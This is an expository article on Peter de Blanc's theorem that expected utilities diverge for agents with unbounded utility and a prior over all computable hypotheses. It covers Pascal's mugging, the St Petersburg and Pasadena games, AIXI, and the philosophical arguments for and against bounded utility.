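# Peter de Blanc's divergence theorem and the debate over bounded utility

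## Expected utility, simplicity priors and Pascal's mugging

Peter de Blanc's divergence theorem is a result in decision theory from December 2007. It concerns agents that don't rule out any computable hypothesis, meaning any hypothesis whose predictions a program can work out for every input in finite time. De Blanc, writing from the mathematics department of Temple University, proved that under fairly weak conditions, if such an agent also cares about outcomes without limit, it can't calculate the value of any action it hasn't tried. The theorem grew out of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, and both depend on older ideas about value and probability.

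A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller can take a slow train that always arrives (utility 6), or a fast connection that works with probability 0.7 (utility 10) and otherwise leaves the traveller stranded overnight (utility 0). The fast connection has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so a traveller who maximises expected utility takes it.

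These numbers describe how an agent gambles, not how much money or pleasure an outcome brings. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's summary in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility has preferences that violate certain axioms. DRMacIver (2022) explains that the utility of an outcome, in their sense, is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for sure and a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The slow train's 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the traveller is indifferent between the slow train and a gamble with a 60% chance of the fast arrival and a 40% chance of a night on the platform.

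A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. If utility has no upper bound, there is no best outcome to mark the top of the scale, so any two outcomes have to fix the units instead. An agent with such a utility function cares without limit in the sense that, for every probability above zero, even one in a trillion, there is some finite prize so good that the agent would give up a sure benefit for that probability of winning it.

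### The St Petersburg game

The expected utility sum always has a value when there are finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, but it may not when there are infinitely many. The standard example goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives its modern form. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads and then pays the player $2^n$ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected value. Heads on the first flip adds half of two dollars, heads on the second adds a quarter of four dollars, and so on. Because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the sum grows without limit.

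An infinite sum converges if its running totals settle on a finite number, as those of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … settle on 1. Otherwise it diverges. Here the running total is ten after ten terms and a million after a million terms, so the expected value exceeds any finite price. Yet the player has a three in four chance of winning no more than four dollars.

The early replies appealed to the declining value of money. Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that value might grow only as the square root of the sum won, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm in 1738. Either proposal makes the series converge, but only for prizes in money. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that raising the prizes can make up for their declining value, so the modern game pays $2^n$ units of utility without specifying what the prizes are. Any agent with an unbounded utility function can face this game, whatever the function's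 shape. Denying that anything is infinitely good does not help, because every prize in the game is finite.

Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied in 2012 that if the agent gives any probability above zero to the offer's being genuine, the offer has infinite expected utility, because even a tiny fraction of infinity is infinite. Their reply has little force against someone who is certain that no such bank exists, but a great deal against an agent that refuses to be certain of such things.

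The sum that defines an expected utility can also depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the player wins $2^n/n$ units of utility if the number of flips, $n$, is odd and loses that amount if it is even. Added in the order of the flips, the terms come to about 0.69. Another order gives half as much, and the terms can be rearranged to give any total. This is worse than an infinite expected utility, which at least ranks above every finite one, because it leaves the agent with no definite value to compare.

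### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

An agent in an unfamiliar world needs a starting probability, or prior, for each hypothesis about how that world works. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general recipe in the 1960s. Treat every hypothesis as a program that generates observations, and let each extra bit of program length halve its weight. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the prior probability of seeing a string of data x is

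$$P(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where U is a universal computer, |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output starts with x. One way to picture the formula, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) uses as the definition, is to feed the computer a random program and ask how likely it is to print something that begins with x. Coin flips produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. To predict the next symbol, the agent divides the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string it has already seen, which in effect throws out every program that has made a wrong prediction.

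The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical string of a million random bits cannot be printed by a program much shorter than itself. The Solomonoff prior is therefore a mathematical version of Occam's razor. No program can calculate the prior exactly, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate it better and better.

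The simplicity prior penalizes only a program's length, not its running time or memory use. A ten-line program that simulates a galaxy therefore gets the same weight as a ten-line program that simulates a marble.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent built on this prior. It initially treats every computable environment as possible, giving simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights as observations arrive and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It doesn't do best in every individual environment. The guarantee also depends on the prior, which can be chosen in different ways. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes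 a "dogmatic" choice under which AIXI expects eternal punishment for leaving some arbitrary course of action, and so may never leave it. The original model uses rewards, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to a general class of utility functions. This raises the question of how large the utilities are allowed to get.

### Five dollars and 3^^^^3 lives

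Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, raised the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Even 3^^^3 has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write out 3^^^^3 in full. But a program that computes it needs only a few lines to define the repetition, and another arrow adds almost nothing to its length.

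The Solomonoff prior does make the stranger's story less probable, because its program has to describe an outer world with enormous computing power and a visitor with access to our world. Yudkowsky granted that this takes many more bits than the English phrase suggests. Suppose the resulting probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still leaves, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. If the number is written as a power of 3, the multiplication only subtracts several million from the exponent, which is itself an immensely tall tower of threes. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that the scenario was meant to show that the size of the world a program describes can grow enormously faster than the penalty for the program's length. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less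 probable, which seems harsh in everyday life but is tiny compared with how much larger the described world can become.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to dismiss because there are many possible gods, and their infinite rewards and punishments are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel. Finite stakes can differ in size, so they don't cancel as easily.

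A person would dismiss the stranger, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He was worried about an AI that worked by some practical approximation of Solomonoff induction. Such a system has no separate common sense with which to reject the result. If its code multiplies probabilities by utilities, a far-fetched claim about 3^^^^3 lives could outweigh everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth. One could change the prior to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Yudkowsky doubted that this change reflected reality, since it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

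Readers most often objected that the threat cancels itself out, because the stranger might instead kill the people if paid and spare them if not. One commenter added that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all anyone knows, doom just as many people, and nobody worries about that. Yudkowsky replied that an agent can't count on the two sides being *exactly* equal. They are different hypotheses with different programs, and an agent that calculates their probabilities without aiming for a particular answer has no reason to get the same number for both. A difference of one part in 2 to the power of a googolplex, multiplied by 3^^^^3, is still about 3^^^^3. Even if the difference favoured refusing to pay, it would still determine what the agent does, so the problem would remain. Yudkowsky's reply seems right for an agent with a Solomonoff prior. A defender of cancellation would need to argue both that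 the prior is perfectly symmetrical and that the stranger's words are no evidence about what the stranger will do.

Another commenter asked why, if Yudkowsky could arbitrarily pick 3^^^^3, nobody could pick a matching probability of 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that the agent has to compute its probabilities by some procedure, and the standard one does not produce a probability anywhere near that small. He also resisted the idea that events must be improbable because they are terrible. For example, the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the number of people it would have killed could not help them work out the answer.

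Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging" (*Analysis*, 2009) restates the case for philosophers, without the computer science, as a dialogue in which a mugger tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal at first resists. He allows a one in a thousand chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but says that the chance of repayment falls as the promised sum rises. So the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep *any* promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 99 days, and Pascal, whose utility is unbounded and proportional to happy days, hands the wallet over. The mugger assures him that no infinite values are involved. Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, may be to settle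 on a single probability before he hears the offer. Avoiding that mistake wouldn't protect an agent with a Solomonoff prior, because its probabilities already fall as the promises grow, but far too slowly to offset them.

### From the mugging to the theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and de Blanc in the summer of 2006, and he published it as an open question. A commenter on the post recalled hearing from de Blanc that any consistent utility function must have an upper bound. Yudkowsky saw no need for a bound in the St Petersburg case. He wrote that the casino's resources are finite, so one can limit the game in one's model of the world and leave the utility function alone. This works for a casino, but it is much harder to see how it works for an agent whose prior includes worlds of every computable size.

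Someone else in the thread observed that you can mug yourself, because the possibility that 3^^^^3 lives depend on your next action exists whether or not a stranger mentions it. De Blanc's paper of that December, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), has no mugger either. It cites AIXI as an example of a system with probabilities over all computable functions, and its result covers a much wider class of priors than Solomonoff's. But the result is narrower than the remark in the thread. *Pascal's Mugging*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts Yudkowsky's post, warns against reading the paper as a proof that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. De Blanc proved that the sum defining expected utility doesn't converge for the unbounded-utility agents his theorem covers.

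## What de Blanc proved and what the proof assumes

In his 2007 paper, de Blanc models an agent's environment as an unknown function h from natural numbers to natural numbers. Inputs stand for actions and outputs for outcomes, so h(7) = 12 means that action 7 leads to outcome 12. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and seen their outputs. It now wants to calculate the expected utility of some input k that it hasn't tried.

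The agent's hypotheses must include every computable function that agrees with the results so far, and each must have a probability above zero. De Blanc also assumed a computable floor under these probabilities. If all possible programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, there must be a program that takes any n and returns a number. Whenever program n is a valid hypothesis, that number must be positive and no larger than the hypothesis's probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable, so this assumption can hold for the Solomonoff prior, which is not computable but has a simple floor that depends only on the program's length. The utility function must be computable and unbounded, or at least its absolute value must never fall below that of some unbounded computable function.

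The expected utility of trying k is the sum

$$EU(k) = \sum_{f \in H} p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

where H is the set of hypotheses, p(f) is the probability of hypothesis f, and U is the utility function. De Blanc proved that under these assumptions the sum does not converge for any untried k. A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

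### A run of good days

Suppose each outcome is the number of good days before the agent's first bad one, and the agent's utility equals that number. For each positive integer m, consider the hypothesis that the past went as observed and any new action brings $2^{2^m}$ good days. A program for this hypothesis has a fixed part, which stores the past observations and does the exponentiation, plus a description of m. Writing m so that the computer can tell where it ends takes about 2 log₂ m bits. The hypothesis therefore has weight at least about c/m² under the Solomonoff prior, where c is a positive constant that depends on the length of the fixed part.

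| m | Good days | Weight (at least) | Contribution to expected utility (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | c | 4c |
| 2 | 16 | c/4 | 4c |
| 3 | 256 | c/9 | 28c |
| 4 | 65,536 | c/16 | 4,096c |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | c/25 | 172 million c |

The contributions grow, so the running total never converges. This happens even if c is extremely small. If storing the agent's past takes a billion bits, c is about 2 to the power of minus one billion, and the first 29 rows add up to almost nothing. But row 30 contributes a number with more than 22 million digits.

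Evidence doesn't help much either. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished online note, describes a similar program for an agent that values happy lives. The program stores every observation the agent has made and then runs m↑↑↑m happy lives (in Knuth's arrow notation, as in 3^^^^3). Those observations can't count against the program, because it reproduces all of them. Tomorrow's observations may refute it, but a slightly longer program that stores them too will still fit everything the agent has seen.

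The same utility function can have a finite expected value for an agent with different beliefs. If the agent thinks a fair coin decides whether each day is good, the expected number of good days before the first bad one is 1. Long runs are possible, but their probability halves with every extra day. The divergence comes from combining unbounded utility with a prior that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability.

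### The general proof

The good-days calculation relies on the Solomonoff prior. If an agent had a much steeper prior, giving row m a weight of, say, one over $2^{2^{2^m}}$, the contributions would shrink. De Blanc's proof covers every computable floor, however steep, so it needs outputs that grow faster than any computable function.

Write φₙ for the function that program n computes, and define

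$$B(x) = \max\{\varphi_n(k) : n \le x\}$$

B(x) is the largest output that any of the programs 0 to x gives on input k, excluding programs that never halt. No program computes B, which is related to the Busy Beaver numbers that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

The first step is to show that B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many inputs. Suppose it exceeded some computable function at only finitely many. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is always above B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own number, some program with number r ignores its input and outputs F(r). But B(r) is the largest output among programs 0 to r, so it is at least F(r), which contradicts F always being above B.

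A large output isn't yet a hypothesis with large utility, so de Blanc defined a map G that rewrites programs. Given program n, the rewritten program G(n) does the following:

1. On an input the agent has already tried, it returns the known result.
2. On any other input, it runs program n on k, takes the output, and searches for the first outcome that is guaranteed to have a utility at least that large in absolute value.

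The search always ends because the utility function is unbounded. A computer can also rewrite a program mechanically, without knowing whether program n halts.

It remains to compare utilities with probabilities. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/floor among the rewritten versions of programs 0 to j, rounded up. This function is computable, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, take the program that produced the record output B(j), rewrite it with G, and call the resulting hypothesis $f_j$. Then

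$$|U(f_j(k))| \;\ge\; B(j) \;\ge\; q(j) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p(f_j)}$$

Multiplying through by the probability gives $p(f_j)\,|U(f_j(k))| \ge 1$. Because B grows without limit, infinitely many different hypotheses each add a term of size 1 or more. The sum therefore can't converge, even if some terms are negative and partly cancel the others. For example, the running totals of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

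De Blanc wrote that G always produces a valid hypothesis, which isn't quite right, since if program n never halts on k, neither does its rewritten version. This error doesn't invalidate the proof, because the hypotheses $f_j$ come only from programs that do halt, and q can skip any program whose floor is zero.

A more direct version of the argument uses programs that can obtain their own number, calculate the floor on their own probability, and output an outcome good enough to outweigh it. If the floor is one in a trillion, such a program outputs an outcome worth more than a trillion. If the floor falls more steeply, the program outputs a better outcome to compensate.

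For the Solomonoff prior, a St Petersburg game gives a shorter proof without the Busy Beaver. The prior *dominates* every computable probability distribution. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines this to mean that, for some constant c above zero, the prior gives every string at least c times the probability that the other distribution gives it. For any computable utility function with no upper limit, one can write a program that flips a coin until it lands heads, then searches the possible outcomes for one worth at least 2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips, and outputs it. This is a computable St Petersburg game, so the prior gives each outcome at least c times the probability that the game gives it. Each possible number of flips therefore adds at least c × 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = c to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them. De Blanc's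 longer proof also covers priors that fall off far more steeply than Solomonoff's.

### A counterexample that wasn't

In 2011 a LessWrong user who found the mathematics hard to follow tried to refute the theorem instead. The post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, sets utility equal to the environment's output and lists hypotheses $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. Hypothesis $f_i$ has probability $3/4^i$ and never outputs more than $2^i$. The probabilities add up to 1, and the expected utility is at most

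$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^i}\,2^i = 3$$

The arithmetic is right and the utility function is unbounded, but de Blanc's theorem also requires the list of hypotheses to include every computable function that fits the data, and this list doesn't. One commenter showed this with the fourth hypothesis, $f_4$. A function that matches $f_4$ on every input tried so far but does something entirely different on the others fits the agent's evidence equally well, so a list that includes $f_4$ must also include that function. This list omits it, and the author conceded the point.

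The author also worried that there might be too many hypotheses for all of them to have positive probability. That would be true if the agent had to consider every function on the natural numbers, but it only has to consider the computable ones, which can be numbered because programs can be. The discussion in the thread did show that the failed counterexample would work if the agent were allowed to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011.

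One commenter in the same thread made a more serious complaint, that de Blanc's result is easy to oversell because the computable floor must supply a number for every program, even when nobody can know whether that program is a meaningful hypothesis. Because of this requirement, the theorem doesn't apply to another commenter's proposal, which was to divide each hypothesis's probability by the utility of its outcome so that the sum would converge. Computing a floor for those probabilities would mean running each program to find out its outcome, and some programs never halt. The complaint correctly identifies a limit of the theorem, but the Solomonoff prior meets the requirement, and so does any prior that assigns positive weights by a computable rule from the program's text alone.

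### From one action to a lifetime

The agent in the 2007 paper makes a single choice and gets a single response. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the theorem to an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever, as AIXI does. This agent evaluates policies, which are rules for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. As before, the probability of every computable environment has a positive, computable lower bound.

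No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so de Blanc needed a definition of what it means for such a utility function to be unbounded in a computable way. He called a function *computably unbounded from above* if some program can compute, from certain finite beginnings of a sequence, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and if these minimums can be arbitrarily high. The good-days function qualifies because once the agent has had five good days and then a bad one, its utility is at least five whatever comes later, and the same holds for any other number. The function qualifies even if we give an endless run of good days some arbitrary finite utility, although no program could then compute the utility of every sequence.

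If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity, and if it is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. The proof repeats the earlier one with environments that reproduce the agent's past and then, whatever the agent does, output a fixed string of perceptions with a large guaranteed utility. These environments fit the past perfectly, so their probabilities stay the same or rise when the agent updates on its evidence.

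Discounting the future avoids the result only if it makes total utility bounded. The sum that diverges runs over hypotheses, not moments in time, and in the 2007 version the agent's utility depends on one immediate response. Total utility is bounded in the standard form of AIXI, because rewards come from a finite set and the discount weights have a finite sum. So although the theorem applies to AIXI's kind of prior, it does not apply to AIXI as Hutter usually defines it.

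The extension of AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also falls outside the theorem, because it allows only continuous utility functions, and these are all bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as one likes. Without continuity there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never does, always does better by waiting one more step. The good-days function is not continuous, because longer runs have ever higher utilities while the endless run has a fixed one.

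De Blanc doubted the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that people care about how they perceive their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves. A commenter in the counterexample thread thought the distinction made little difference, because perceptions are an agent's only evidence of what it has achieved. On this view, one can replace the utility of an outcome with its average over all the worlds that fit the agent's perceptions. But that average is itself an expected utility, and it may not exist.

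Alex Mennen's 2012 proposal, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, drops the assumption and lets utility depend on everything that happens in the program the agent takes to be its world. Mennen noted that the sum might still fail to converge if these utilities were unbounded, so he assumed a bound. The happy-lives argument suggests that he was right to be careful, because it assumes nothing about perceptions and requires only that a program can find worlds with provably large utilities.

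De Blanc ended the 2009 paper with four ways out:

- make utility depend on something other than perceptions, in which case convergence will depend on the particular function
- use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions
- consider fewer hypotheses than all computable environments
- bound the utility function, which he thought might be the simplest.

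### Divergence without a mugger

In Pascal's mugging, the agent can use expected utility to reach a definite decision, even if that decision seems wrong. An agent covered by de Blanc's theorem can't use expected utility even to choose between tea and coffee, because that choice involves the same hypotheses and the same divergent sum.

The mugging raises an endless series of hypotheses, although the story stops at one number. An agent that takes the stranger seriously should also consider that it may need the five dollars tomorrow, when another stranger could have power over 4^^^^4 lives, and then consider the stranger who might come the day after. Refusing to deal with muggers would protect the agent from the first stranger but wouldn't remove any of these hypotheses from its calculations.

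If utility is unbounded above but not below, every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, so drinking coffee ranks no higher than walking off a cliff. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined, as in the Pasadena game. Comparing two actions by summing the *differences* in their utility, hypothesis by hypothesis, can fail too. The hypotheses in de Blanc's proof cancel out, because they give the same outcome for every untried action, but the agent also has hypotheses on which coffee leads to a vast number of good days and tea leads to one ordinary day. If G treats the two drinks differently in this way, the same proof shows that the sum of the differences doesn't converge either.

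A real system has limited time, so it would have to stop adding at some point, perhaps by ignoring programs above a certain length. It would then get a finite number for every action. In a convergent sum, the stopping point makes little difference because later terms matter less and less, but here they can matter more and more. Suppose the even rows of the good-days table bring good days only to an agent that drinks coffee, and the odd rows only to one that drinks tea. After the first few rows, each row outweighs all the earlier ones together. An agent that stops at row 30 drinks coffee, one that stops at row 31 drinks tea, and one that stops at row 32 drinks coffee again. A faster computer would let the agent add more rows, but would not bring it any closer to a stable preference.

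Commenters on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* disagreed about whether cutting off the infinite tail helps. One argued that it doesn't, because a sum that diverges at infinity may also become enormous at a point one can reach in practice, and even a future in which humanity only settles the galaxy involves gigantic utilities. Another replied that a cutoff certainly helps with the problem of summing infinitely many terms. That is correct, but the cutoff only makes the total finite, and the agent's choice between tea and coffee would still depend on the row where its programmers placed it.

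## The case for bounded utility

With a bounded utility function, an agent can closely estimate an action's expected utility without considering every hypothesis. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has included hypotheses that carry 99.9999% of its total probability, the remaining ones can change the expected utility by at most one millionth. This works for any prior, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no outcome is good enough to make up for a tiny probability.

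A bound doesn't have to change which outcomes the agent prefers. If we replace every utility n with n/(n + 1,000), then 1,000 becomes 0.5, a million becomes about 0.999, and more is still better. Only the agent's attitude to gambles changes. It would previously have given up a sure million for a one in a thousand chance of anything above a billion, but now no prize is large enough to make it give up the million at those odds.

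Defenders of bounded utility offer it as a fix for agents with a Solomonoff prior. They also argue that unbounded preferences conflict with simple principles of choice, whatever the agent believes.

### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a short proof of such a conflict in 2022. Take some ordinary outcome X₀ and an endless series of prizes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that the agent would rather flip a fair coin for X₂, and get X₀ if it loses, than have X₁ for certain. The same holds for each later pair of prizes, and a coin flip for X₁ is better than X₀. An agent whose utility has no upper limit can always find such a series. Now consider the lottery

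$$Z = \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac14 X_1 + \tfrac18 X_2 + \tfrac1{16} X_3 + \dots$$

where the fractions are the probabilities of the prizes. Replace each prize with the coin flip that the agent prefers to it. Where Z would have paid X₀, the agent flips for X₁. Where Z would have paid X₁, it flips for X₂, and so on. Christiano assumed a principle called dominance, which holds that if you replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better. So the new lottery must be better than Z. But its chance of paying X₁ is half of 1/2, its chance of paying X₂ is half of 1/4, and the lost coin flips leave X₀ with a probability of 1/2. These are the same probabilities as before, so Z is better than itself.

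The proof doesn't use a Solomonoff prior or numerical utilities, or require the agent to be able to compare every pair of options. An agent can avoid the contradiction by treating all gambles of infinite value as incomparable, but then it won't care whether it gets an extra dollar in every outcome.

That escape fails if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the values, measured from X₀, are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the pairs contribute −1/4, −9/16 and ever larger losses, so every part of the lottery is worse than X₀. If we instead leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the contributions are +1/2, +3/8, +27/32 and so on, so every part is better than X₀. To get a contradiction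 here, Christiano needed only a much weaker principle, that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. He thought that anyone who insists on unbounded utility in both directions should probably stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, although he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

Christiano's doubts began with practical questions. When he tried to work out the value of speeding up technological progress, using a utility proportional to population size, he found no sensible way to get a coherent answer.

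### Sure losses

The philosopher Vann McGee argued for bounded utility in 1999 with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky went through a version of this argument in *Trust in Bayes*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent can take any of an endless series of bets on when that happens. The table gives the payoffs of the first four bets in units of utility.

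| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 3 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 4 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| Expected value | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.03125 | |

Each bet has a positive expected value, so the agent takes them all and then loses one unit no matter when the first tails comes up. The stakes roughly double from one bet to the next, so nobody could keep the series going against an agent with bounded utility.

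Yudkowsky replied that this game has no best plan. However many bets the agent has taken, one more would raise its expected winnings, just as there is always a larger integer. An agent can therefore take any finite number of bets and refuse the package of infinitely many. He added that bounding utility doesn't remove the difficulty. If utility can't exceed 1, someone can offer the agent 0.5 today, 0.75 if it waits until tomorrow, 0.875 if it waits another day, and so on. An agent that always waits for the better offer waits forever and gets nothing.

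A commenter objected that McGee's concern was narrower. An agent that judges bets one at a time needs the value of a package of bets to equal the sum of their individual values, and bounding the utilities guarantees this. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post that argues for bounded utility, compared the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to go to plus or minus infinity depending on how you group the terms, but nobody concludes from this that there is a largest integer. One weakness of McGee's example is that the loss requires infinitely many bets.

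*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an example with only two tickets and two decisions. Lin, who values money linearly, owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to an identical game played with a different coin. The ride there costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin has already landed and that his ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth. In a variant where she plans ahead, she pays $50 to avoid learning a game's outcome.

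Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you would like one option at least as much as another whatever the answer to some question, you should like it at least as much before you know the answer, even when the question has infinitely many possible answers. The version for finitely many answers is central to standard decision theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that its usual defences work equally well for the infinite version. That seems right for the argument from Lin's wasted $50, since learning how many times a coin landed is an ordinary kind of learning.

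They object to preferences that give rise to St Petersburg games, because such a game is better than each of its prizes yet worse than anything that beats all of them, so no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the game. This isn't quite the conclusion that utility must be bounded, since they have no objection to an infinitely good outcome, such as a heaven that beats any number of earthly days.

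### The price of a bound

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that avoiding these problems has a drawback. In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

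Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects must be at least one of *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits turning down an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

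An agent with bounded utility is timid. If n good lives have a utility of 1 − 1/n², then ten good lives for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3^^^3 good lives (and otherwise none) is worth only 0.9. A curve that approaches its bound more slowly moves the point at which the agent becomes this cautious, but every bounded curve has such a point.

A bound on total welfare can also lead a planner to choose an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose a million people each care only about their expected number of happy years. One policy gives each person 4.9 extra happy years. The other gives everyone 10 if a single coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, an average of 5 each. A planner whose utility flattens out after a few million total happy years chooses the first policy, although everyone affected would have chosen the second.

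The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) takes Beckstead and Thomas's story as a reason to set decision theory aside when the values are huge. People can do that, since they managed without decision theory for most of history. But a machine that chooses by calculating expected utility needs someone to write another rule for it to fall back on.

### What the mugger can still get

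If the most that an agent can lose is L, and paying the mugger costs it c, then it pays only when

$$p \times L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

where p is the probability that paying prevents the loss. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a demand that costs 20 units and a cap of 20 billion. The agent pays if it thinks that the mugger has a better than one in a billion chance of delivering the full amount. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, so 3^^^^3 lives have no more effect than 20 billion units.

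The protection this gives depends on the bound. Suppose that losing five dollars is as bad as losing a thousandth of a life. If the bound is the value of the 8 billion lives of people now alive, the agent pays when the probability is above one in 8 trillion. But many people think that human extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent so many future lives. If the bound leaves room for 10^30 future lives, the agent pays at any probability above one in 10^33. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis reaches that level if its program is about 110 bits longer than the program for a near certainty, which is the size of about 14 characters of text.

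Yudkowsky supposed that the probability of the stranger's story had enough zeros to fill a Bible. Either bound would protect an agent against a story that improbable. A mugger with a less improbable story could still exploit the agent, so the agent would have to estimate probabilities around one in 10^33 well enough to tell such stories apart. Lowering the bound would make these estimates unnecessary, but it would also make the agent indifferent to most of the future.

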